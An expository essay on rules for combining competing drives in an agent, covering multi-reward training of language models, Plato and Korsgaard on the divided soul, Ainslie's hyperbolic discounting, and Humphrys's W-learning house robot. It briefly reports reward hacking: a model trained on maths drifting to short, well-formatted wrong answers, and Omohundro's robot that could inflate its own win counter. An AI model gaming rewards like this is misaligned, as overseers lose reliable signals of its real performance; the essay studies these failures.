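# Aggregation rules that protect minority drives in an agent made of subagents

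## How one drive can override the others

An agent is anything that chooses actions in order to bring about some outcomes, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a computer program. Most complex agents contain tendencies that favour different actions. A hungry and tired animal can forage or sleep, but not both at once, and a person who gives some credence to two moral theories may find that they recommend different acts. The agent therefore needs a procedure for turning its competing tendencies into a single choice. Many of the obvious procedures let the strongest tendency decide everything. Researchers in three fields study how the agent should choose: philosophy, social choice theory (the study of voting and other collective decisions) and reinforcement learning (the branch of computer science in which programs learn from numerical rewards).

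A drive is a standing tendency inside an agent to bring about some outcomes rather than others. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations*, a research agenda on the motives of language models, uses the word in nearly the same sense, and uses "priorities" for whatever determines which drive overrides which. A subagent is a part of an agent that a theorist models as having its own preferences, and sometimes its own beliefs. A theorist can write down which actions hunger favours, and by how much, without believing that hunger is literally a separate agent. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) models large language models in the same way, though whether trained networks really contain such parts is an open question.

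An aggregation rule turns the subagents' preferences into one choice or one policy, which is a full plan of what to do in each situation. The rule may give each subagent a weight, which is its share of influence before any decision comes up.

An agent can combine its drives early or late. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares two simulated agents, each with four bodily needs, in the same grid world. One learned from a single reward that merged all four needs. The other had a separate learner for each need and added up the learners' ratings of each action before moving. The second agent needed almost no random exploration, and when the experimenters froze one need at an abnormal level, it kept the other three steady, which the first agent failed to do. Both agents still add across needs, though,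 and addition can cancel a drive at either stage.

### Three drives and four rules

Suppose a robot can work fast, work carefully, or halt. Each of its three drives scores every option from 0 to 10.

| Drive | Weight | Fast | Careful | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the task | 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Save effort | 0.3 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Avoid damage | 0.2 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Careful is a compromise option: no drive ranks it first, but it is acceptable to all of them.

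The usual rule is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by the drive's weight and adds the results. Fast gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.7, Careful gets 6.6 and Halt gets 4.2, so the robot works fast. A weighted vote on first choices also picks Fast, by a wider margin. The drives to finish the task and to save effort both rank Fast first, which gives it 0.8 of the vote. Halt gets the remaining 0.2 from the drive to avoid damage, and Careful gets nothing. A cruder rule takes the option with the highest single score in the table, which is the 10 for Fast.

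Only the fourth rule chooses differently. It picks the option with the highest minimum score, which is Careful (5, compared with 0 for both Fast and Halt).

The other drives override a drive when its preferences make no difference to what the agent does, now or over a long run. Under the weighted sum, they override Avoid damage. Even if Avoid damage had given Careful a full 10, Careful would have reached 7.0, still short of the winning 7.7. No set of scores between 0 and 10 would have changed the outcome, so the robot behaves as if it didn't have the drive.

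This happens because a sum lets gains on one drive offset losses on another. The weights determine how much gain on one drive offsets a given loss on another, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) observes of rewards in language model training. Here, one point for finishing the task offsets two and a half points of damage. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) calls the result "constraint neglect", where a model's strong performance on one objective, such as correctness, hides a critical failure on another, such as safety.

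Their remedy is a compromise between averaging and the lowest-score rule. They put the rewards on a common scale, writing Z for each rescaled reward, and then compute −(1/k) ln(average of e^(−kZ)). When k is close to zero, this formula gives the plain average, and as k grows, it approaches the lowest reward. On a test of medical answers, their largest model scored 0.254 with this formula and 0.207 with averaging at the best point of each training run. By the end of training, the scores were 0.217 and 0.042. In the single runs where they broke the scores down, the model gained accuracy and completeness but lost some communication quality.

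### The scale problem

The table relies on the unstated assumption that a 9 from avoid damage means as much as a 9 from save effort. Multiplying the damage scores by ten, to 0, 80 and 90, preserves their order and the ratios between them. Yet the weighted sum now picks Careful, with 21.0 against 20.4 for Halt and 7.7 for Fast. This is the scale problem. The scores of different drives have no common unit, so choosing a drive's unit in effect sets its weight and can change which option is chosen. With a multiplier below about 1.7, the robot works fast. Between 1.7 and 13 it works carefully, and above 13 it halts.

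Humphrys describes the same effect in *W-learning with subspaces (test in House Robot)*, where a simulated robot's drives compete for control. Scaling up a drive's rewards doesn't change the actions it recommends, but it makes the drive win more often. One drive, meant to make the robot follow walls, turned out to prefer standing still with a wall in view. With a large enough reward for that drive, the robot would stand there indefinitely.

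The problem gets worse when people supply the scores. Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a home entertainment system that learns from rewards each resident gives with a handheld dial. A resident who gives rewards twice as large should not get twice the control, and residents who know they are training the system will try all kinds of strategies to steer it. Watching behaviour doesn't reveal the right unit either. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) notes that two reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well if one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, and strongly favours rules that ignore such changes, as rules that use only rankings do.

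The vote on first choices returns Fast whatever unit the avoid damage drive uses, so it solves the scale problem but does not protect the minority drive. The highest-score rule switches to Halt after the multiplication, because 90 is higher than 10. The lowest-score rule still picks Careful after the multiplication, but adding 6 to every damage score changes its choice to Fast, because the lowest scores become 6 for Fast, 5 for Careful and 0 for Halt.

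The scale problem also arises when developers train language models with several rewards. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer gets credit according to how its reward compares with the others'. Developers commonly add the different rewards together before making this comparison. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists sensitivity to scale among the faults of this practice. When Montero and colleagues trained models to call software tools, the large reward for correct calls overshadowed the small one for correct format, and formatting did not improve until step 25.

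Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, standardise each reward within its group before adding the rewards together, rather than after. To do this, they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Humphrys had considered a similar fix and rejected it because standardising cancels any multiplier the designer has applied to a drive's scores. The drives remain unequal, and the designer can no longer adjust the inequality. Liu and colleagues get around this by applying weights after standardising, but they found that the weights often fail to do what the designer intends. If one objective is much easier than the others, the model tends to pursue it regardless of the weights. Giving the easy reward only after the hard one has passed a threshold worked better.

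### Three ways to be a minority

A minority drive loses under simple rules because it has little weight, because other drives outnumber it, or because it is seldom active. The drive "Avoid damage" has the first two handicaps. When all drives have equal weight, Careful has the highest sum (20, against 19 for Fast and 17 for Halt), so the drive lost under the sum rule because of its low weight. Fast still wins the vote on first choices, two to one, because the other drives outnumber "Avoid damage".

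It is easier to miss that a drive is rarely active, because this does not show up in a single decision. In GRPO and related methods, the model learns from a reward only when the answers in a group differ on it. If each answer succeeds with probability p, the answers in a group of G differ with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is 99 percent at p = 0.5 but only 15 percent at p = 0.02 or p = 0.98. The model therefore learns as rarely from a requirement it nearly always meets as from one it nearly always fails.

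Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) show in *Make Sparse Rewards Count* that even after standardising, a reward's total signal over a batch, measured as the sum of its squared credits, is proportional to this fraction. They correct for this by multiplying the rarer reward by the square root of the ratio between the two fractions, up to a cap. In the case just given, the factor is about 2.6. On a tool-calling task, the typical run reached a format score of 0.8 at step 14 or 15 with the correction, at step 19 with standardising alone, and at step 34 with plain GRPO. Final performance was much the same as with standardising alone, so the correction mainly made learning faster.

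### Losing once and losing for good

Any rule for settling disagreements between drives must sometimes decide against some of them. This isn't obviously a problem, since a drive that loses one decision may win the next. It is worse for a drive to lose influence permanently, which happens when the outcome of one decision reduces its say in later ones.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed two easy rewards overriding a harder one in a model learning mathematics. The model received equally weighted rewards for giving a right answer, using the correct format and keeping the answer short. The last two were easy to earn. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as the model came to produce mostly short, well-formatted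 wrong answers. Few right answers then remained in any group for training to reinforce, which made recovery difficult. Yuan and colleagues call this "shortcut lock-in".

The damage was still present at the end of training. With fixed equal weights, one model's average accuracy on three mathematics tests fell from 56 percent before training to 38 percent afterwards. When the weights instead shifted during training towards whichever reward was lagging, unstable or stagnant, accuracy rose to 61 percent, but this lowered the format score to 70 percent, compared with 94 percent with fixed weights.

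Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, model an AI's decisions as the product of cognitive patterns that gain and lose influence through selection. If that is right, a tendency that keeps losing during training may disappear. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that an agent should not depend on its subsystems being similarly powerful. For example, when two neural networks train against each other, the training signal vanishes if one gets too strong.

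### Which drives deserve protection

One reason to protect a minority drive is that it may track something the others miss. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to the brain in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*. The hypothalamus has separate circuits for goals such as feeding, drinking and mating. Each goal is an imperfect stand-in for evolutionary fitness, and they argue that the goals approximate fitness better in balance than when one takes over. Addiction is their example of a system stuck on a single goal. The paper draws on a range of cases and reports no new experiment, but it is plausible that one goal's errors do less harm when other goals can interrupt it.

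A drive may also matter in only a few states but be very important there. For example, a robot's drive to avoid damage might matter only when it reaches a staircase. Humphrys advises raising such a drive's reward slowly until it starts to win the one or two states that are crucial to it, and then stopping. If the reward keeps rising, the drive wins more and more states until it dominates the robot.

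Finally, someone may have promised that the drive would influence decisions. This is clearest when a drive represents a particular person's wishes, as with the residents and their dials. Shelton gives each person's feedback an equal, limited amount of vote to spread over situations. In one simulation, one source rewards trips round a left-hand loop and another rewards trips round a right-hand loop. An agent that maximises the sum has no reason to leave whichever loop it settles on. Under Shelton's rule, most of each source's vote goes to the fork, and the agent picks a direction at random each time it gets there.

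Some drives, however, are harmful. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a chess-playing robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to make the counter as large as possible, a sub-program that raises the counter directly will do better than one that plays chess. A rule that guarantees every drive a share of control would also guarantee one to that sub-program. Omohundro also holds that when a whole system acts irrationally, the cause is often a conflict between parts that are each rational. An agent with circular preferences can use up its resources without becoming better off by its own standards. That is a reason to merge drives into one consistent set of preferences, even if some drives lose out.

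Protecting minority drives can also amplify errors. Montero and colleagues replaced one reward's labels with coin flips and measured how much influence that reward kept. It had about 2.1 times an equal share under a strict lowest-score rule and about 1.2 times under their softer formula.

Some drives do not need protection. In Humphrys's best house robot, the drive to return to the charging plug had such a small reward that it never won control, but the other drives took the robot past the plug often enough anyway.

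## The divided person: rule by reason, a constitution, or a bargain

A person is the oldest case of an agent with competing drives. In *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Plato divides the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, and argues that reason should rule the other two. Later writers have disputed both this division and the claim that reason should rule. Some think a procedure or a bargain could replace reason in that role.

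### The argument from conflict

Socrates, the main speaker in the dialogue, starts from the principle that a thing cannot use the same part of itself to act in opposite ways towards the same object at the same time. An archer can push and pull a bow at once only because one hand pushes while the other pulls. Similarly, thirsty people sometimes refuse to drink. Something in them urges them to drink and something else forbids it, so by this principle they must have at least two parts. Plato calls the part that thirsts "appetite" and the part that forbids "reason", because its refusals come from calculation.

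The argument depends on a narrow account of thirst. Socrates says that thirst as such is a desire for drink, not for good drink or any particular amount. If thirst included a judgement that drinking was good, a thirsty person who refused to drink might only be correcting that judgement, and there would be no need to posit a second part of the soul.

Spirit is the source of anger and indignation. Plato's evidence for it is a story about Leontius, who noticed corpses at the place of execution and wanted to look at them, but also felt disgust. He covered his head, then gave in, ran up to the bodies and told his eyes to take their fill. Since Leontius was angry at his own desire, Plato concludes that anger is not a kind of appetite. It isn't reason either, because small children and animals have plenty of it.

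Refusing a drink may not require two parts. A single agent can notice that the water is cold and dirty, count the cold in favour of drinking and the dirt against it, and decide to stay thirsty. The principle may also produce too many parts. A person can crave a food and feel sick at the thought of eating it, and neither reaction comes from calculation or anger, so appetite would have to split again.

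### What reason's rule gives the other parts

According to Plato, each part of a just person's soul does its own work. Reason rules because it is wise and plans for the whole soul. Spirit enforces reason's decisions, and the two keep watch over appetite. Appetite is the largest part of the soul and reason is a small one, so if votes were weighted by size, appetite would always win. Plato therefore protects reason, the minority, by giving it the final say on everything.

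Appetite's interests count too, because reason must know what benefits each of the three parts as well as the whole. Plato also wants the parts to agree to this order. A person has the virtue of moderation when all three parts believe that reason ought to rule. He compares such a person to a musical scale, which needs its low, middle and high notes.

These assurances are weak, though. Reason alone judges what is good for appetite, and appetite cannot appeal. A little later Plato describes a rebellious part as naturally fit to be a slave, which is hard to reconcile with the talk of agreement. Ordinary thirst does affect what the person does, since reason usually has no objection to a drink. But if reason objects to a desire every time it comes up, it overrides that desire permanently, and nothing in Plato's order counts against this.

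### Souls with other rulers

In Books VIII and IX of the *Republic*, Plato describes four worse ways to govern a soul and matches each to a type of city. Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, reads them as four faulty principles of choice. Timocratic people follow honour, and may be unable to surrender in war even when that is best for their city. Oligarchic people follow prudence and money. They satisfy the desires that are beneficial or essential for survival and hold down the rest, because those are unprofitable. Plato thinks such a person is in a way two people, and Korsgaard compares the arrangement to rich people ruling a discontented working class. A strong enough temptation can make the oligarchic person lose control.

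The democratic person treats all pleasures as equals and hands control to whichever desire turns up, as if by lot, until that desire is satisfied. This is the aggregation rule most generous to minority drives in the *Republic*. Korsgaard illustrates the problem with it through a student called Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. A title in a bookshop catches his eye, but before he gets to the book he meets a friend, who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he leaves before the beer arrives, and by then his head hurts too much to study. Several desires had a turn, but all he got was a short walk. Korsgaard grants that taking turns need not go this badly, but she objects that the democratic person can do nothing to prevent it and depends on luck for desires that fit together.

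The tyrannical person is the extreme case of one drive overriding the rest. A single erotic desire makes the entire soul serve its purposes. Reason keeps working in such a person, but Johnstone, a philosopher at McMaster University, argues that it no longer determines for itself what is good. It has to desire and pursue as good whatever goal the ruling desire sets. If Johnstone is right, a drive can lose its own preferences as well as its control over decisions. A guaranteed vote would then be useless to it, because it would vote with the ruling desire.

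### A constitution instead of a contest

Korsgaard wants to replace what she calls the combat model, which she finds in David Hume's description of earlier moral philosophy. On this model, reason and passion are two forces, and whichever wins determines what the person does. She objects that this leaves no clear difference between an action and a blush or a muscle spasm, since all of them would just result from forces in the person. Adding a person who chooses between reason and passion does not help either. Someone who chooses by comparing their merits has already sided with reason, and it is hard to see how else a person distinct from both could choose.

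In Korsgaard's alternative, the constitutional model, appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision. Similarly, in a city, the people ask for roads or better medical care, the rulers say yes or no, and officials do the work. The procedure gives the result its authority. A jury's acquittal stands even if new evidence later shows that the defendant was guilty, and the winner of an election holds office even if someone else would have done the job better. She argues that neither a city nor a person can act as a single agent without some procedure of this kind.

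On the combat model the stronger drive wins, whereas on the constitutional model every inclination, strong or weak, is a proposal that reason puts to the same test. In Korsgaard's reading of Kant, the test is whether the person could will the principle behind the proposed act as a universal law. Making a desire ten times as intense doesn't change the result, so the scale problem does not arise at this step. It returns when two proposals both pass. For example, eating and sleeping are both permissible, so the test doesn't settle which a hungry and tired person should do first.

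Korsgaard's argument seems to imply that unjust people cannot act at all, just as a city in civil war cannot. She answers that a bad action is still an action, as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. Her example is Harriet, who has every legal and psychological freedom but settles each important choice by asking Emma what to do, so she governs herself in form only. A person can likewise follow desire with too little reflection, without being helpless against it.

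Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) distinguishes the constitutional model from rule by reason. On the constitutional model, people identify with their whole constitution, and follow reason only because the constitution gives it the job of ruling. She takes the argument from Kant's theory of the state. Suppose that ninety-eight people out of a hundred want majority rule and the other two want Solomon to rule alone. The ninety-eight can't settle the matter by outvoting the two, because the dispute is about whether the majority should rule. Kant's solution is a republic, in which separate offices carry out the functions of government and nobody's rights depend on anyone else's will, including the majority's. Korsgaard concludes that Kant must also reject "the despotism of reason" inside a person.

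By analogy, a minority drive would keep its standing no matter how many other drives opposed it. But this standing is only a right to make proposals, and reason could reject all of them.

The tyrannical person is a hard case for Korsgaard, because she holds that acting justly is what makes someone a unified agent, and an obsession can apparently unify a person too. She admits that the tyrant's unity is not fragile in the way the oligarch's is. She compares the tyrant to a psychotic who organises everything around a delusion and loses touch with the world. But she calls this a sketch and says her argument needs a fuller treatment of the point.

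### Nietzsche's imperious impulses

Nietzsche, in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), denies that any part of a person is a neutral judge. He thinks each basic impulse would like to see itself as the purpose of existence and the rightful master of the others. "Every impulse is imperious", he writes, and so each tries to philosophise. In his view, philosophers' arguments mostly defend conclusions their impulses had already reached. He makes a partial exception for scholars, whose impulse to knowledge may run on its own, like a small clock, while their real interests lie in family, money or politics. He thinks the order of a philosopher's deepest impulses makes them who they are.

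Sinhababu groups Nietzsche with Hume, since both think that desire drives all action and practical reasoning, and contrasts them with Plato, Kant and Korsgaard. Plato thinks the thirsty person refuses to drink because of reason's calculations. A follower of Nietzsche would look for a desire stronger than the thirst, such as a wish to stay healthy, that made use of those calculations. The person behaves the same way on either account, so everyday examples of self-control can't show which is right. Nietzsche supports his view with sharp observations about philosophers and does not propose a test.

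If Nietzsche is right, an inner constitution is a settlement imposed by the winning impulses, and a minority drive has only as much protection as its allies can provide. He describes Stoicism, the ancient school that prized rational self-control, as a form of tyranny over oneself. But a theory in which no part of the person rules still needs to explain how most people keep to plans for weeks or years.

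### A bargain between successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2012), in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, has an explanation. In his theory, the competing parts are interests that dominate at different times, and they conflict because of the way people discount the future. According to the hyperbolic discounting formula, a reward of size A that is a delay D away has the present value

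V = A / (1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. Value falls steeply over the first few hours or days of delay and much more slowly after that.

A review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses the writer John Cheever as an example. In the morning, someone like Cheever plans to be productive in the evening, but in the afternoon he prefers to drink, and the plan fails. Suppose a drink at 3 p.m. is worth 60 and an evening's work at 8 p.m. is worth 100, with k = 0.2 per hour.

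| Time of judging | Value of the drink | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 60 / 2.4 = 25.0 | 100 / 3.4 = 29.4 |
| 12.30 p.m. | 60 / 1.5 = 40.0 | 100 / 2.5 = 40.0 |
| 3 p.m. | 60 / 1 = 60.0 | 100 / 2 = 50.0 |

The preference reverses at 12.30 p.m., although neither reward has changed. Economists usually assume exponential discounting instead, in which value falls by a fixed percentage for each hour of delay. The ratio between the two values then stays constant, so the preference never reverses.

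The interest in working is an unusual minority drive because it is the stronger one all morning and loses only when the person has to act. One remedy is to act early, for instance by pouring the gin away at breakfast. Ainslie is more interested in personal rules, such as never drinking before the day's work is done. A person with such a rule treats today's choice as a precedent. At 3 p.m. they compare a series of drinks with a series of evenings' work, rather than one drink with one evening's work.

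Suppose that on Monday at 3 p.m. the person expects to do every day until Friday whatever they do now. The five drinks have a present value of 60 + 10.3 + 5.7 + 3.9 + 3.0 = 82.9, and the five evenings of work have a present value of 50 + 14.7 + 8.6 + 6.1 + 4.7 = 84.1. Work therefore wins narrowly, though with a series of four days it would still lose, by 79.4 to 79.9. The person is as impatient as before and wants the drink just as much. The rule works because even at 3 p.m. the person cares somewhat about the rest of the week, and now expects today's choice to determine what they do on those days.

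The most attractive plan on Monday afternoon is instead to drink today and work from Tuesday onwards, which is worth 94.1. The rule therefore holds only while the person believes a lapse today would lead to more lapses. This is like a repeated game in which players cooperate because one betrayal would end the cooperation. A good excuse, such as a birthday, lets the person drink without giving up that belief, so people who live by such rules are always tempted to find excuses.

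Ainslie regards the hyperbolic curves as well established, and says that people have persistent conflicts of motive that conventional utility theory can't explain. His bargaining account is less well established. He concedes that "we experience ourselves as basically unitary", and that the bundling of choices has received surprisingly little recognition if it really is central to how people form intentions.

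He also warns that personal rules can become compulsive. When every choice is a test case for a long series, a trivial lapse puts the whole series at risk, and people may start to guard the rule at the expense of its purpose. A dieter may be unable to enjoy dinner with friends, or may binge after one biscuit because the rule has already failed. The long-range interest, which needed protection at 3 p.m., then overrides the other drives, like the ruler of Plato's oligarchic soul. A rule with some room for the short-range interest, such as drinking only at weekends, serves the long-range interest less fully but probably gives people fewer reasons to look for excuses.

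### Whether the parts are agents

These theories describe parts of a person as if they were people, and sceptics think that such talk is mostly metaphor. Paul Shorey's notes to the *Republic* list several such sceptics. Aristotle would have regarded Plato's inner harmony and inner civil war as mere metaphor. Descartes held that the soul is a unit and that its supposed lower part is really the body. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen thought a conflict between reason and passion was meaningless if it implied that reason was a faculty separate from the emotions. More recently, the social theorist Jon Elster has argued that in ordinary cases there is exactly one person, who has to sort out their own conflicting motives.

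A worry about regress lies behind this. A theory that explains a person's choices by a part that thinks and chooses must also explain how that part chooses, and it makes no progress if the part needs parts of its own. Plato is open to this objection because his account of moderation requires appetite to believe that reason should rule, and only something rather like an agent can have beliefs. His argument about thirst requires only opposed tendencies. Korsgaard can reply that her parts are roles in a procedure and that only the whole person acts. Ainslie's interests are patterns of preference that follow from the discount curve, so one can calculate when each will dominate, as in the table above, without supposing that any of them thinks.

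The two sides may also mean different things by a self. Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, distinguishes a persona, which emerges from mental processes, from the substrate that makes those processes possible. A persona could be a stream of memories, a personality or a set of values. Several personas can conflict within one substrate, so Plato's argument is more convincing about personas than about the substrate. Roelofs recommends that personas coexist democratically. That leaves open which democratic rule to use, and any vote based on rankings would face the limits described by Arrow's theorem. Some philosophers have suggested a moral parliament to represent rival moral theories.

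In the choice of an aggregation rule, whether the parts can exploit the rule matters more than whether they are literally agents. Thirst does not exaggerate to win a vote, but a person who wants a drink at 3 p.m. can use all their intelligence to find an exception to the rule they made that morning. A rule that protects the morning's plan has to withstand this even if only one person was ever involved.

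## Robots and simulated animals with a separate learner for each need

When each drive is a separate computer program, an experimenter can swap one aggregation rule for another and measure the effect. In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1996) described eight ways of controlling a simulated house robot and tested six of them. The robot has to vacuum up dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way, and return to a plug to recharge. It can't finish one job before starting the next, because fires start at random and people keep walking through and leaving dirt. It must also go up close to a person to tell family from stranger.

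A points system defines success. The robot gains 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for reaching the plug. It loses 1 point for getting in the family's way and 0.1 for each step that a stranger goes unwatched or a fire burns, plus another 0.5 if the fire is large.

### One learner or several

The basic method is Q-learning. For every situation x and action a, the learner keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the total future reward it will get after taking that action. Suppose it takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in situation y. It then moves its estimate towards

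r + γ max_b Q(y, b),

which is the reward it just received plus the value of the best action b available next. The discount factor γ, 0.6 in these experiments, makes later rewards count for less. Once the estimates are good, the learner simply takes the action with the highest Q-value.

A single Q-learner trained on the whole points system scored 6.285 points per 100 steps. There were 1.2 million possible situations and nine actions, and it never had time to experience most of them. A hand-written program with strict priorities (fires first, then people, then dirt) scored 8.612.

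Humphrys then gave the robot five Q-learners, one each for dirt, the plug, strangers, family and fire. Each had its own simple reward and received only the part of the situation relevant to it. A sixth learner acted as a switch, learning from the overall points which of the five should control the robot in each situation. This raised the score to 13.641.

### W-learning

Humphrys's own rule, W-learning, needs no such switch. Each learner i proposes its favourite action a_i along with a number W_i(x), and the robot carries out the proposal with the highest W. The number estimates how much the learner loses when the robot obeys a different learner. After each step, every learner except the winner moves its W towards

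Q_i(x, a_i) − (r_i + γ max_b Q_i(y, b)).

The first term is the value learner i predicted for its own proposal. The part in brackets is the value it got instead, which is its reward r_i plus the discounted value of the robot's resulting situation y.

Suppose the fire learner's Q-value for moving towards smoke is 0.5, but the robot moves towards dirt instead. The fire learner gets no reward, and its best Q-value in the new situation is 0.4. Its loss is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.26, so its W for the original situation moves towards 0.26. If this W rises above the dirt learner's, the robot will move towards the smoke the next time it is in that situation.

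The winner's W-value is not updated, because a learner whose chosen action is executed has no loss. Updating it would pull the value towards zero until another learner overtook it, and control would keep switching between learners. All W-values start at zero or below so that no learner leads just because of a high starting value.

This rule helps two kinds of minority drive. A drive that seldom matters can still win the few situations in which it has a lot to lose, if the other learners have little at stake there and therefore have low W-values. An outnumbered drive can also win, since one learner losing 0.5 beats three losing 0.3 each. A drive with low weight is still at a disadvantage, because a learner whose rewards are a tenth the size will have W-values a tenth the size.

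The formula also assumes that learner i will choose every action from the next step onwards, because it uses the value of the best next action b. W therefore measures the loss from being overridden once, and may greatly understate the loss to a drive that the others override permanently.

For W-learning, Humphrys added three learners to the original five: one to identify people, one to follow walls and one to head for open space. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates, searched for the learners' reward sizes that gave the highest overall score. He used the same kind of search for a simpler rule, in which the robot obeys the learner with the highest Q-value.

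| How the robot chose its actions | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One Q-learner for everything | 6.285 |
| Hand-written priorities | 8.612 |
| W-learning, with W based on a partial view | 13.446 |
| Learned switch | 13.641 |
| W-learning, with W based on the full situation | 14.871 |
| Highest Q-value wins | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

The large jump from one learner to several is the most reliable result here. Smaller differences are harder to interpret because the search chose new reward sizes for each rule. For example, the learner that watches strangers got a reward of 0.60 under W-learning and 0.14 under the highest-Q rule, while the plug learner got 0.01 and 0.41. The search in effect solved the scale problem separately for each rule, so each score reflects both the rule and how well the search chose the reward sizes.

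### Why consulting the losers scored lower

W-learning takes account of what the losing learners lose, and the highest-Q rule ignores them. Yet W-learning scored 13.446 and the highest-Q rule 15.313. Humphrys found this surprising, because it is easy to construct cases where the highest-Q rule does badly:

| Q-value for | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Learner B | 0 | 0.9 |

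The highest-Q rule picks action 1, for a total of 1.1. Under W-learning, B would lose 0.9 if action 1 were taken, while A would lose only 0.1 if action 2 were taken, so B wins and action 2 is taken, for a total of 1.9. A makes a small detour, and B gets nearly its best possible result.

Increasing B's rewards would fix this case, but Humphrys points out in *W=Q (Maximize the Best Happiness)* that it makes the opposite case worse. In a second situation, where the two learners' values are swapped, B should make the detour. B's rewards would have to grow by more than 22 percent for B to win the first situation and shrink by more than 18 percent for it to lose the second, so no single multiplier works for both.

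He explains the scores by saying that the house contains few situations like this. Nearly every learner has to move towards or away from something. If actions 1 and 2 are almost equally good for A, they are probably moves in similar directions, so they are almost equally good for B too. B's 0 then becomes something like 0.8, and ignoring B does little harm.

This explanation is plausible, but the table of scores suggests another. In the basic version of W-learning, the fire learner sees only where the smoke is. It has one W for "smoke to the north", whether the dirt is also to the north or on the opposite side of the room, so its W averages over cases where the dirt learner's action would help and cases where it would hinder. When Humphrys used neural networks to base each W on the full situation, the score rose to 14.871.

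Negotiated W-learning removes the need to estimate losses. All the house robot's learners choose among the same nine moves, so each can look up its own Q-value for a rival's proposal. A random learner starts in the lead with a W of zero. The others calculate what they would lose from its action, and the one with the largest loss takes the lead if that loss exceeds the leader's W. This repeats until no learner can overtake the leader, which took two or three rounds on 98 percent of steps. This version scored 18.212, the best result, so letting the learner with the most to lose choose the action worked best once the losses were accurate. Humphrys still thought it an open question which approach was better in general.

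Consulting the losing learners also helps when someone adds a drive to the robot. Under negotiated W-learning, an existing learner raises its bid if the new learner's actions would work against its drive, whereas under the highest-Q rule its bid stays the same whatever the new learner does.

### Compromises that no learner proposes

Negotiated W-learning does not protect the drive to avoid damage in the three-drive example, if the scores are treated as Q-values and the weights are ignored. The drives to finish the task and to save effort both propose Fast, and the drive to avoid damage proposes Halt. The drive to avoid damage loses 9 if the robot works fast, and the drive to finish the task loses 10 if the robot halts. The second loss is larger, so the robot settles on Fast whichever drive starts in the lead. No drive proposes Careful, because none ranks it first.

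Humphrys, in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, proposes a rule that looks at every action and picks the one whose largest loss is smallest:

min_a max_i [Q_i(x, a_i) − Q_i(x, a)].

The largest loss is 9 for Fast, 4 for Careful and 10 for Halt, so the robot works carefully. When the learners share the same actions, he sees no advantage in the round-by-round negotiation. When they don't, they can discover their losses only by trying things out, and W-learning approximates the rule of choosing the action whose largest loss is smallest.

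He also considered picking the action with the highest minimum score, a rule he traces to the philosopher John Rawls. He objected that a learner with very low Q-values for every action would always be the worst off, and would control the robot without gaining much. Measuring losses avoids this problem. In the three-drive example, adding 6 to every damage score switched the highest-minimum rule's choice to Fast but left every loss unchanged.

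Multiplying the damage scores by a constant can still change which action the smallest-loss rule picks, though in this example the rule is less sensitive to scale than an equally weighted sum. It picks Careful for multipliers between about 0.44 and 10, while the sum picks it only between 0.875 and 4. Negotiated W-learning switches straight from Fast to Halt at a multiplier of about 1.1.

In *Full list of action selection methods*, Humphrys sorts rules by whether they use Q-values or losses, whether they look at the extreme case or the total, and whether they consider all actions or only proposed ones. The last distinction turns out to matter most in the three-drive example:

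| Rule | Choice among proposed actions | Choice among all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single Q-value | Fast | Fast |
| Smallest largest loss | Fast | Careful |
| Highest total of Q-values | Fast | Careful |
| Smallest total of losses | Fast | Careful |

The two rules based on totals always select the same action from a given set, because an action's total loss is a constant minus the total of its Q-values.

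### The lone learner against the majority

Adding up the learners' Q-values finds the compromise here, but Humphrys expected it to fail a learner that faces an unrecoverable loss. Suppose action 1 is worth 5 to one of seven learners and nothing to the rest, while action 2 is worth nothing to that learner and 1 to each of the other six. The totals are 5 and 6, so the robot takes action 2.

The first learner's value of zero for action 2 means that its chance won't come back. If the robot could take action 2 now and action 1 a step later, that learner would value action 2 at 0.6 × 5 = 3. Summing the values sacrifices the first learner's only chance for six small gains that the others could perhaps have collected at any time. Increasing the first learner's rewards would let it win here, but also in situations where it has little at stake. Under W-learning, it has to beat only one rival at a time,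 and its loss of 5 exceeds any other learner's loss of 1.

Humphrys thought that with many learners, a robot that maximises the total would always play safe, or would dither between goals and finish none. The highest-Q rule has the opposite fault of pursuing one goal single-mindedly, and he placed W-learning between the two. He also considered a suggestion by Tony Prescott to count the winner's gain minus the losses it causes the others. This protects the lone learner in a small group but not in a large enough one.

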